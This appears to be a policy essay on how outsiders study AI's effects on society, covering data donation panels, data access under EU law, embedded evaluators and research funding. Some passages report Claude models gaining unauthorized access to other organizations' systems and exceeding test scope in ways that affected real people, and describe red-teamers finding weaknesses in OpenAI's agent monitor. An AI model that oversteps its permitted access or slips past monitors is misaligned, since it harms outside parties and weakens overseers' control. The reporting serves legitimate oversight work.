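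For *How People Use ChatGPT*, two researchers recruited participants through Clickworker, which pays people for small online tasks. A program on each participant's computer removed names and contact details before the conversations were uploaded. Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in every country, and coursework was about as common as work.

The share of conversations in which people expressed themselves, rather than asking for information or a finished task, rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in each country. The share also rose within individual users' histories, so new users joining ChatGPT can't fully explain the change. OpenAI's 2025 study found that 11% of messages were this kind of expression. That doesn't contradict the country figures, because it is a share of messages rather than conversations and covers the whole world.

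The researchers also looked for topics without using a fixed list. They found religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, and Urdu–English translation in Pakistan. OpenAI's 24 categories merge these uses into broader groups, so an economist who relied on OpenAI's statistics would not see them.

Two thirds of the donors were men, and in India 77% were. The researchers expect the data to understate the share of AI use that is for work, because people who do small paid tasks online are less likely to have office jobs. Heavy users also dominate the totals. Half of the donors had 60 conversations or fewer, but the average was 162.

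Wang and colleagues got their data from Measure Protocol, a company that pays people to share records of what they do online. With over 1.1 million prompts, they could study 43,100 conversations about finance and 41,500 about health. Under 4% of these came from Gemini, so the data is much better for studying ChatGPT than for comparing chatbots.

The Rutgers panel has more than twice as many conversations as OpenAI's 2025 study. It also covers politics, for which Anthropic's June report gave no estimate. About 7.8% of the panel's conversations involved politics, government or law, and just over half of these concerned personal matters such as the user's own taxes or benefits. People asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations. That would be about 580 conversations in the whole panel, and a study of 300 people would probably have found too few to analyse. However, the chats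 don't show whether people checked claims in another browser tab.

The figures also depend on how researchers define a topic. Rutgers reports that health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, but 22% were about health when a model checked every conversation and counted emotional support as health. Outsiders can't reread the conversations to decide which figure is more useful, because Rutgers publishes only totals. Independent researchers also have to protect privacy, so their readers face some of the same limits as readers of company reports.

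Researchers can use a panel of this size to study even fairly rare harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 99 people if all 65,689 adults in the panel used ChatGPT in the same week. The panel's members average only about one conversation a week, so the number in any given week would be lower, but the researchers have a year of data.

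Recruiting more volunteers doesn't correct for bias in who volunteers. Suppose people in a crisis are half as likely to join a panel as other people. The panel would show a rate of about 0.075% instead of 0.15%, even with a million members. Researchers can adjust for age and sex by comparing the panel with a national survey, but no survey measures how many people refused because of what was in their chats.

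Company data have a similar problem, since each company sees only its own customers. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) warns that a change in how much an occupation appears to use AI may reflect who has joined a platform. It compares the companies' figures with a survey that asks workers directly about their AI use. Browsing records can also cover several companies. Pew Research Center (2025) examined the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults and found that 49% had visited a page mainly about AI, such as a chatbot's website or a news article. Such records show which sites people visit but not what they ask chatbots.

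### Records from organizations that use AI

An employer can often see how AI affected the work, which a chatbot company can't. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

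That is good evidence that the extra code wasn't much worse, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much done. Developers who have to double their number of changes can split the same work into smaller pieces. Even if the share of changes that are reversed stays constant, the number of reversals doubles too. A firm that reverses 2% of its changes would go from 20 reversals to 40 if it went from 1,000 changes to 2,000.

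According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. A chat log would show a developer getting working code from an AI system, but not whether anyone used the software.

For research on productivity, then, outsiders may have better data than the AI companies. Employers can also link the use of AI to pay, promotions and departures. An employer that has spent heavily on AI may not want to publish a failure. But if one employer refuses to share its data, an economist can ask another, whereas there is no other source for OpenAI's logs.

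### The AI Observatory

Anka Reuel, who complained that nobody could corroborate the companies' reports, co-leads the AI Observatory, which tries to corroborate them. Guo described it in August 2026 as a public platform for independent data on how people use chatbots. Its researchers come from Stanford, MIT, the Data Provenance Initiative and other institutions.

They combined 24,521 conversations from seven datasets that earlier studies had collected with users' consent. The conversations took place between 2023 and 2025 and contain 85,633 turns, each a prompt and its answer. About 5,000 people took part, using 52 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Shayne Longpre, the project's other leader, told Guo that "no single company report tells the whole story".

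The Observatory's team also ran its conversations through the filter that Anthropic has used to pick out work-related ones. The filter removed 48% of them, and those contained more sensitive content than the ones it kept. This supports the complaint that company reports can leave out the uses that worry people most.

Suppose, for example, that 10 of 100 conversations are sensitive, and a filter removes 48 conversations, including 8 of the sensitive ones. The sensitive share falls from 10% to about 4%, even if every conversation is labelled correctly. A reader who applies the lower figure to all chatbot use will think sensitive conversations are less than half as common as they are.

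But Anthropic built the filter to study work. Questions about marriage and illness mostly have nothing to do with work, so a filter that works will remove many sensitive conversations. The 48% would be evidence of avoidance only if Anthropic had presented the filtered data as representing all use, or had refused to study the rest. Its 2026 reports cover personal use. Outside researchers filter their data too. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* excluded conversations labeled explicit or adversarial before sampling.

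The Observatory's sample is also small and self-selected. It averages about five conversations per person and 470 per model, too few to say much about most of the models. Its 48% figure depends on the mix of students, programmers and paid volunteers in the seven datasets the team combined. The finding that filtering can hide sensitive use is therefore more reliable than the percentage, which shouldn't be applied to Claude's users.

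The Rutgers panel has nearly 140 times as many conversations, but the Observatory covers more companies. The Rutgers panel is therefore a better starting point for learning how common a particular use of ChatGPT is, while the Observatory is more useful for finding differences between chatbots that a larger study could then test.

### Terms of service and safe harbours

Researchers who only analyse donated files rarely need anything from the company, but those who test a chatbot automatically may break its terms of service. OpenAI's terms, for example, have barred users from extracting its output by automated means. *We Need Google Trends for AI* (Marsh, 2026) reports that companies often block such tests. Researchers can send prompts through a company's programming interface instead, but the answers may differ from those ordinary users get.

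In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked companies to make two promises to researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The companies would not sue these researchers, and would not suspend their accounts unless the decision could be independently reviewed. Without the second promise, a company could still stop a study by closing the researcher's account.

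In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University for breaking its terms. Their volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. A similar extension for chatbots would carry the same risk. Downloaded chat histories are safer because the company provides the files itself, although it could make them slower to obtain or leave out useful details.

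A safe harbour would protect researchers who collect their own data, but it wouldn't give them any of the company's data, such as how many voters ask its chatbot about an election.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

During three German state elections in 2024, Marsh and colleagues at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, asked Microsoft, Google and OpenAI how often people used certain election terms in prompts. Microsoft gave them some counts, which rose from 2,000–4,000 prompts per state in August to over 6,000 in September. The data didn't show what people had asked, and the researchers couldn't refine their request after seeing the first results.

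They modelled the request on Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which wasn't fully in operation at the time. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. A regulator, rather than the company, vets the researchers and decides whether a request is valid. Article 40(12) lets researchers get publicly accessible data without this vetting.

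As of early December 2026, researchers can't yet use Article 40 to demand data on ChatGPT. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the Act's strictest tier, but OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The designation doesn't cover other companies' chatbots. Researchers can already demand data on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, because they are part of Google's search engine. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* announces one of the first requests under the new rules, to find out whether the summaries take readers away from news sites.

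Even in January, the rules may not cover conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that asking for the names of local candidates should fall under the Act, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. But OpenAI must assess risks from systems related to its search service, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one. Article 40(12) will probably help less, since most conversations are private.

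The procedure has also been slow. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that by May 2026, seven months after the procedure opened, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained access. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe AlgorithmWatch as already using its access in September, so researchers may have begun to get access since then.

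DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is a team's account of requesting data from TikTok on the day the system opened. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator rejected the request for failing five of the seven criteria. Among other things, the team hadn't proved its vetted status or said enough about its independence from commercial interests. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so less experienced researchers may find it even harder.

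### Where company logs are still necessary

Outside researchers can now answer many questions about common uses of ChatGPT. They can estimate how often people ask about health or politics, and follow how one person's use changes over several years. They could also test for skill loss in people who donate their chat histories, without a company's help, since the histories would show which tasks those people had given the chatbot.

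Sudden changes are harder to study. The Rutgers panel has about 9,300 conversations a day, so a problem that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about once a day. If a model update doubled the rate, researchers would see about two cases a day and might need weeks to rule out chance. OpenAI could see the change within hours, and it knows which users got the new version and when.

Outsiders also lack data on smaller products and on businesses that build AI into their own software. Researchers can learn little about companion chatbots from a panel of ChatGPT users, and an employer's records cover only that employer. An AI company that runs a model for thousands of businesses can compare them if its contracts allow it.

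Deliberate misuse is the hardest topic to study without the companies' permission, because someone who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails is unlikely to donate their chat history or join a panel. WildChat's anonymity may have attracted some of these users, but nobody can tell what share of all misuse they represent.

The hypothetical university from the earlier sections had the comparative advantage in societal research as long as it could produce more than a quarter of its output with full access to the logs. A panel like the one at Rutgers may well be enough for research on health, schoolwork and politics. For fraud, the university would still produce almost nothing, however many volunteers it recruited.

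## Outside access to models and internal records

Outside researchers need access to a company's models, its internal records, or both to answer some questions. A panel of volunteers can show how often people ask ChatGPT about their health, but it can't show whether OpenAI's staff knew that some of the answers were bad, or whether a model has a dangerous skill that its developer has trained it not to use.

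### From ordinary use to model weights

Researchers with black-box access to a model can only send it prompts and read its output, which sometimes includes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including the weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves), and lets researchers retrain the model.

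In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels that combine these types of access with how much the company tells the evaluator.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
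| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A large improvement in what the model can do |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Deeper access helps evaluators find rare problems. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who sends the prompt 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing that answer. With grey-box access, the evaluator can calculate how likely the answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its words, without waiting for it to appear. With white-box access, the evaluator can also retrain the model to stop refusing and find out what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

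Evaluators also need time and information, which can include training data, the company's own test results and details of its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest assessments take more than 20 working days.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign should give external evaluators "appropriate" access. That can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the code doesn't explain what each standard requires. Charnock and colleagues suggest using their three levels of access to define these standards. If regulators agree, a company could meet the lowest standard by giving evaluators black-box access and very little information.

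These levels are less useful for research on society, because Charnock and colleagues designed them for tests of dangerous capabilities. A researcher might want to know, for example, why a company kept a feature that seems to make lonely people more dependent on its chatbot. Internal records, such as the results of experiments on users, might help answer that question, but the model's weights would not.

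### Promises and negotiations in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to accept embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal tools and records. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

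Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence" a few days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, though it said pooled or government money would be better. Accenture also uses Claude Code more than any other Anthropic customer, so it has business reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

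On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The Associated Press quoted the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR.

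Four days later, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people who knew about the talks. They said both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though one source thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while firms new to the work need its approval for their reports until they know the models better. OpenAI said that it normally cuts confidential details rather than seeking approval of entire reports, and that evaluators may disclose any large cuts.

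These replies confirm part of the anonymous account. Both companies keep some power over what evaluators publish, and Anthropic's right to approve reports by new firms is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. But the terms vary, and under one contract that Reuters saw, the laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. It can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

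OpenAI plans to let outside groups test its models during training, when changing course may be easier than after release. It has also let outsiders examine its internal safeguards. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week project in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, tried to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities.

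### Trade secrets and redactions

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the evidence and share their conclusions, along with as much of the evidence as they can.

The companies worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to a competitor. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees observe the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally pass on what they learn.

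These worries are reasonable, given that METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But under strict separation, evaluators who see only one company couldn't compare it with others. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

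A single fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. If a company finds a way to make its models improve much faster, competitors would like to know how, and so would anyone judging whether people can keep control of the process. METR ran into this problem when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic said its heavy redactions were meant to keep confidential details from helping other AI developers move faster.

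METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing, but METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that seeing the underlying evidence matters more in AI than it might elsewhere. An accountant checks a company's books against agreed rules, so investors can rely on the result without seeing every receipt. But AI evaluators have no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control, so their verdicts are partly personal judgments. Cotra argues that the field can't develop proper standards unless the evidence behind those judgments is public.

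### What deeper access changed

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent it. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

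The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples the company had withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

A little extra access was enough to change that judgment. The reviewers relied entirely on the internal report and didn't have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change any conclusions during the publication review. This is good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate some criticism. It doesn't show what the company would do about a much worse finding, or whether evaluators write more cautiously when they know a company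 can veto their work.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also differed on research speed. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two.

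METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. The public statement was accurate on that measure, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

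METR had much more information for its own assessment of research speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

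Even with this access, the result depended on how METR analysed the data. Its main estimate from test scores was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. Some of the uncertainty came from the subject itself, since Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

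A company can also discover its own mistakes when it shares records with an outsider. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling transcripts for METR in August, the company found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

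Government institutes get deep access to some models too. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without the security safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 test runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its report in August, more than two months before Anthropic's analysis.

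Not everyone thinks METR is independent enough to do this work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers with a flat no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

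Social ties evidently didn't stop METR from criticizing Anthropic. In May 2026, METR said that Anthropic's previous report on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about risk (METR, 2026). The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access, a power that banks don't have over government supervisors.

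### Who gets deep access

Companies seem to give their deepest access to people who study catastrophic risk. Since October 2025, METR has used company access to study sabotage by AI models, misalignment, automated AI research and the monitoring of AI agents. METR was founded to study such risks, so these topics reflect its own interests as well as the companies' choices.

Other evaluators work on similar subjects, though. Accenture will test models and safeguards, SecureBio specializes in biological risks, and the UK institute tested Mythos 5 for hacking. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed in part, covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but not job losses. Companies also publish their own research on most of these dangers.

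Researchers on social topics have had less access. In Anthropic's usage data pilot, the teams from Stanford and Oxford received tables of results and never saw a conversation. OpenAI has invited economists to work with its employees, but on joint projects that it reviews before publication.

METR received only aggregate data for its study of Claude Code, but for its assessment of research speed it could interview employees and examine internal records. Privacy probably explains the difference, since the first study used customers' conversations, while the second mostly used the company's records about itself. Distrust of METR can't explain it, because METR did both studies.

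Privacy doesn't explain why social researchers haven't had the second kind of access. A psychologist could read a company's internal experiments on emotional reliance, or interview the people who design its chatbot, without opening any customer's conversations. METR's assessment suggests that such access is practical. It examined how much AI speeds up skilled work, which is close to a question a labour economist would ask.

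This pattern fits poorly with the specialization argument. If companies were leaving society and the economy to outsiders because outsiders can study them more efficiently, they would have good reason to give those outsiders the records they need. Instead, they have given access to their records mainly to people who check research the companies already do.

Companies may want evaluators because they need someone to verify their claims that a model is safe to release. Both the EU code and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic has signed, call for outside evaluation. Companies face less pressure to admit sociologists. Few social scientists may have asked for this access, but outsiders can't tell without a record of refused requests.

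A desire to avoid bad news explains only part of the pattern, since companies that wanted to hide all of it wouldn't have let METR find weaknesses in their monitoring. But customers have little reason to sue over a weakness in internal monitoring, while internal records about emotional reliance might give them a strong one. Limited resources are a poor justification for the difference in access, at least at Anthropic. It already has rules, equipment and desks for six METR employees, so adding one psychologist would take little from its alignment research.

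## Money, computing power and independence outside the companies

Outsiders need money as well as data to study AI's effects on society, because they have to pay economists, recruit participants and run models. If nobody funds this work, the topics that companies leave to outsiders will go unstudied. Governments and foundations provide much of this money, and the US government has been cutting its support for social science.

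### Public and philanthropic funding

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the US agency that funds university research in most fields outside medicine. Its social science directorate ordinarily funds more than 60% of American social and psychological research, according to *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science* (McMurray, 2026). *The Future of NSF Support for Economic Research* (American Economic Association, 2026) lists AI's effects on the labour market among the subjects NSF has supported.

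Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculated that the directorate's budget fell by 40% between fiscal years 2024 and 2026. Congress had given NSF's research account the same $7.18 billion in both years and had said that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level. In April 2026, NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposed closing the directorate, which had $150 million in 2025, and requested $655 million for AI.

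The request isn't law, and an NSF spokesperson told McMurray that the directorate "has not been shut down". But NSF has already stopped offering some of the money. In August 2026 it announced 12 funding opportunities for foundational research, none of them from the social science directorate, according to COSSA's *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026). NSF also dropped political science, public policy and several related fields from its graduate fellowships, so fewer students may train to study how governments should handle AI.

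Research capacity is hard to rebuild once it is lost. Rhea Eskew, a psychologist at Northeastern University who studies colour vision, told McMurray that he had laid off his technician and most of his assistants after his NSF grant ended in July. An economist who had to close a long-running survey of workers would lose the chance to compare the same people before and after their employers adopted AI.

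When governments cut social science, the argument from comparative advantage gives companies a reason to do more of it themselves or to pay outsiders to do it. In the invented example with full access to data, the university could produce 2 societal studies, and the company had to spend 30% of its budget to bring the total to 3.5. If the university loses 40% of its budget, it can produce only 1.2 studies. It keeps its comparative advantage, because it still gives up 0.5 alignment results for each study. But the company now has to produce 2.3 studies to keep the total at 3.5, which takes 46% of its budget.

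Foundations have replaced some of the money. In October 2025, ten of them, including the Ford and Mozilla foundations, announced Humanity AI, which the MacArthur Foundation describes as a five-year, $500 million initiative. If they spend it evenly, that is $100 million a year on AI and society, which is large compared with the $150 million that NSF's directorate had for all its subjects. However, the initiative also covers the arts, education and community organizing. According to the MacArthur Foundation, its first $18 million in grants went to policy research, journalism, public education about AI, and helping institutions adopt it.

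Public funders can also favour technical work. *Studying People to Study AI* cites the Alignment Project as a grant programme aimed mainly at technical safety. The UK AI Security Institute launched the programme in 2025 with £15 million. A year earlier, the British government had announced £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI's risks, such as deepfakes. Outsiders who depend on such grants may end up studying the same topics as the companies.

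### Computing power

Lack of computing power is a weaker excuse for leaving societal questions unanswered. Suppose a researcher uses a model that costs $2 per million words to label 250,000 conversations of 1,500 words each. One pass costs $750. Asking 17 questions in separate passes, about as many as the Stanford team asked in Anthropic's pilot, costs $12,750. Training a frontier model, by comparison, costs hundreds of millions of dollars. An interview study may need no computing power beyond a laptop.

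Some societal research needs more money and computing power. To test whether a more flattering chatbot makes people lonelier, for example, a researcher might retrain an open model and run it for thousands of volunteers over several months. Public computing programmes could support a study like this.

The largest American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. In its first two and a half years, it connected about 900 research teams and educators with computing, data and models (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). NSF is now making it permanent and has awarded $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, for a centre to run it. The money covers coordination, training and a website where researchers apply.

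Much of what NAIRR offers comes from its partners. More than 25 are in the private sector, according to NSF, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (Government Executive, 2026). A researcher who turns to NAIRR to avoid depending on AI companies may therefore still use their products. The programme's stated goals include faster scientific discovery, a larger AI workforce and more trustworthy models, but not research on how AI changes jobs or politics.

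Britain and the EU own more of their equipment. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 GPUs. JUPITER, a German machine in the EU's shared supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, has about 24,000. Many projects share each machine, and training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs. These computers are too small for universities to compete with the companies, but more than large enough for most research on how people use AI.

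Besiroglu and colleagues wanted public programmes to give priority to work that companies neglect. Without such a rule, scientists who already know how to use a supercomputer are likely to get most of the time on it. Researchers in fields such as sociology may need a programmer more than they need extra GPUs.

### Studies that need people

Experts who want to study people describe different obstacles. *Studying People to Study AI*, from August 2026, draws on a survey of 93 researchers and interviews with 17 of them. In the survey, researchers from every discipline struggled with shortages of time, money and participants, with no significant differences between disciplines. They also valued studies with human participants more highly than their current practice would suggest.

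In interviews, researchers described what takes up their time. One had to recruit several times because scammers kept posing as participants with the right qualifications. Three who worked on health had trouble reaching doctors or patients. Another said that work outside the laboratory depends on partnerships with other organizations and "might be 10 times as much time investment for a smaller scale". A colleague of one interviewee wanted to go back to testing models on a computer, which can produce a good result in a few months.

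Supervisors and colleagues can also discourage this work. One doctoral student described an adviser who cared only about benchmarks and building more capable AI. The student planned to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another feared that colleagues would respect her less as a theorist if she did human studies, because they would dismiss them as women's work. More money wouldn't solve either problem unless the funder also insisted on a different topic or paid for a second supervisor.

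The study is limited as evidence about outside researchers in general. The team recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI, and 91% of those surveyed were in North America or Europe. People who agreed to an interview probably already favoured research with human participants. Only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, so the interviews can't show whether company researchers find such studies easier. Survey respondents reported the obstacles they felt, which may differ from those that actually stopped their work.

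One finding supports the specialization argument. Interviewees said that nonprofits and companies often lack formal ethics review, which makes it harder for them to study people, especially in risky settings. A policy manager at a nonprofit dealt with this by funding fellowships for university students. Universities already have ethics boards, so they can study vulnerable users without first setting one up. A company could create its own board, but outsiders might not trust it to stop a study the company wanted.

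### Staff and speed

AI companies can also hire away the people who would do outside research. A typical doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. Jurowetzki and colleagues, cited by Chesterman and Loy, found a growing net flow of AI researchers from universities to industry, and found that more frequently cited researchers were more likely to move.

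This is stronger evidence about machine learning than about social science. AI companies have hired some economists, but thousands more work elsewhere, and most historians and sociologists have had no job offer from these companies. Societal research is more at risk from a shortage of people who understand both the models and the social questions, because those are the people companies most want to hire.

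Academic publishing is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to "three years in the rest of the world" because frontier models change so quickly. Most AI researchers avoid this delay by posting their papers online first.

Publication is often a small part of the wait for outside research. Suppose a psychologist needs six months to win a grant, two for ethics approval, four to recruit participants, six to follow them and three to publish. The study takes 21 months, and posting the results online before publication saves only three. By then, the company will probably have replaced the chatbot that the participants used.

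How much slow publication matters depends on the question. A test of whether one model gives bad medical advice can be out of date within months, but a study of whether translators' wages fell after 2023 will still be useful in 2030. Nobody could have done the wage study much sooner, because the wages had to change first. Outsiders can also work quickly when the data are ready. In Anthropic's pilot, the Stanford team's paper came out less than four months after the last conversation in its sample. Slow publication is therefore a reason for companies to test new models themselves, but a poor reason to think that outsiders can't study AI's long-term effects.

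### Company grants and free credits

Companies can fill some of the funding gap. Besides Anthropic's economic grants of $10,000 to $50,000, OpenAI offered up to $2 million in December 2025 for outside research on AI and mental health, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000. The largest of these grants would cover only a third of the $300,000 study that one interviewee had to abandon.

Companies also give researchers free credits for using their models. OpenAI's programme has offered up to $1,000. In the labelling example above, that would pay for one question but not for 17. Anthropic's equivalent has given priority to AI safety and alignment, so it is of little help to an economist. Credits can also influence research, because a researcher with free access to one company's model is more likely to study that model and to use it as a tool for studying other things.

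Financial ties between universities and technology companies are older than ChatGPT. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, examined computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of 33 who worked on AI ethics and whose funding could be traced, 58% had received money from a large technology company. Counting other ties, such as past employment, raised the figure to 97%.

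These numbers show how hard it was to find an AI ethics professor without industry ties at a leading computer science department. They don't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions, since the definition of a tie is broad enough to include an internship ten years earlier. Four elite departments are also a poor guide to the law schools and economics departments that do much of the research on society.

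Relying on a company for funding can affect research even if the company never asks to see a draft. Suppose a researcher has a 50% chance of winning another $50,000 grant from the company, but thinks that publishing a result that embarrasses it would reduce the chance to 30%. Publishing then has an expected cost of $10,000. A professor with a large government grant can ignore this, but someone whose only funder is the company may choose a safer question next time. Cuts to public funding therefore make company grants more influential, even if the companies don't change the terms.

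### Grants as evidence of good faith

Defenders of the companies can use this argument to support the opposite conclusion. It would be strange for a company that wanted to avoid a topic to pay independent researchers to study it and let them publish whatever they found. A company that believed in specialization, however, would keep its own staff on alignment and pay universities to do the societal research.

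OpenAI's mental health grants support this defence. The company offered the money even though parents had sued it in August 2025 over their teenage son's suicide, and research on the subject could produce evidence for future plaintiffs. The grants may also have helped its reputation while it faced the lawsuit, but a company interested only in its reputation could have chosen a safer subject.

A company can pay for outside research and still avoid questions it doesn't want answered. American tobacco companies funded university scientists for decades, and much of that work dealt with the general biology of cancer and other diseases rather than the dangers of smoking. The companies could let the scientists publish freely because they had already influenced the research by choosing which proposals to fund. An AI company could do the same by paying for studies of how chatbots comfort lonely people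 but not studies of whether chatbots make people lonelier.

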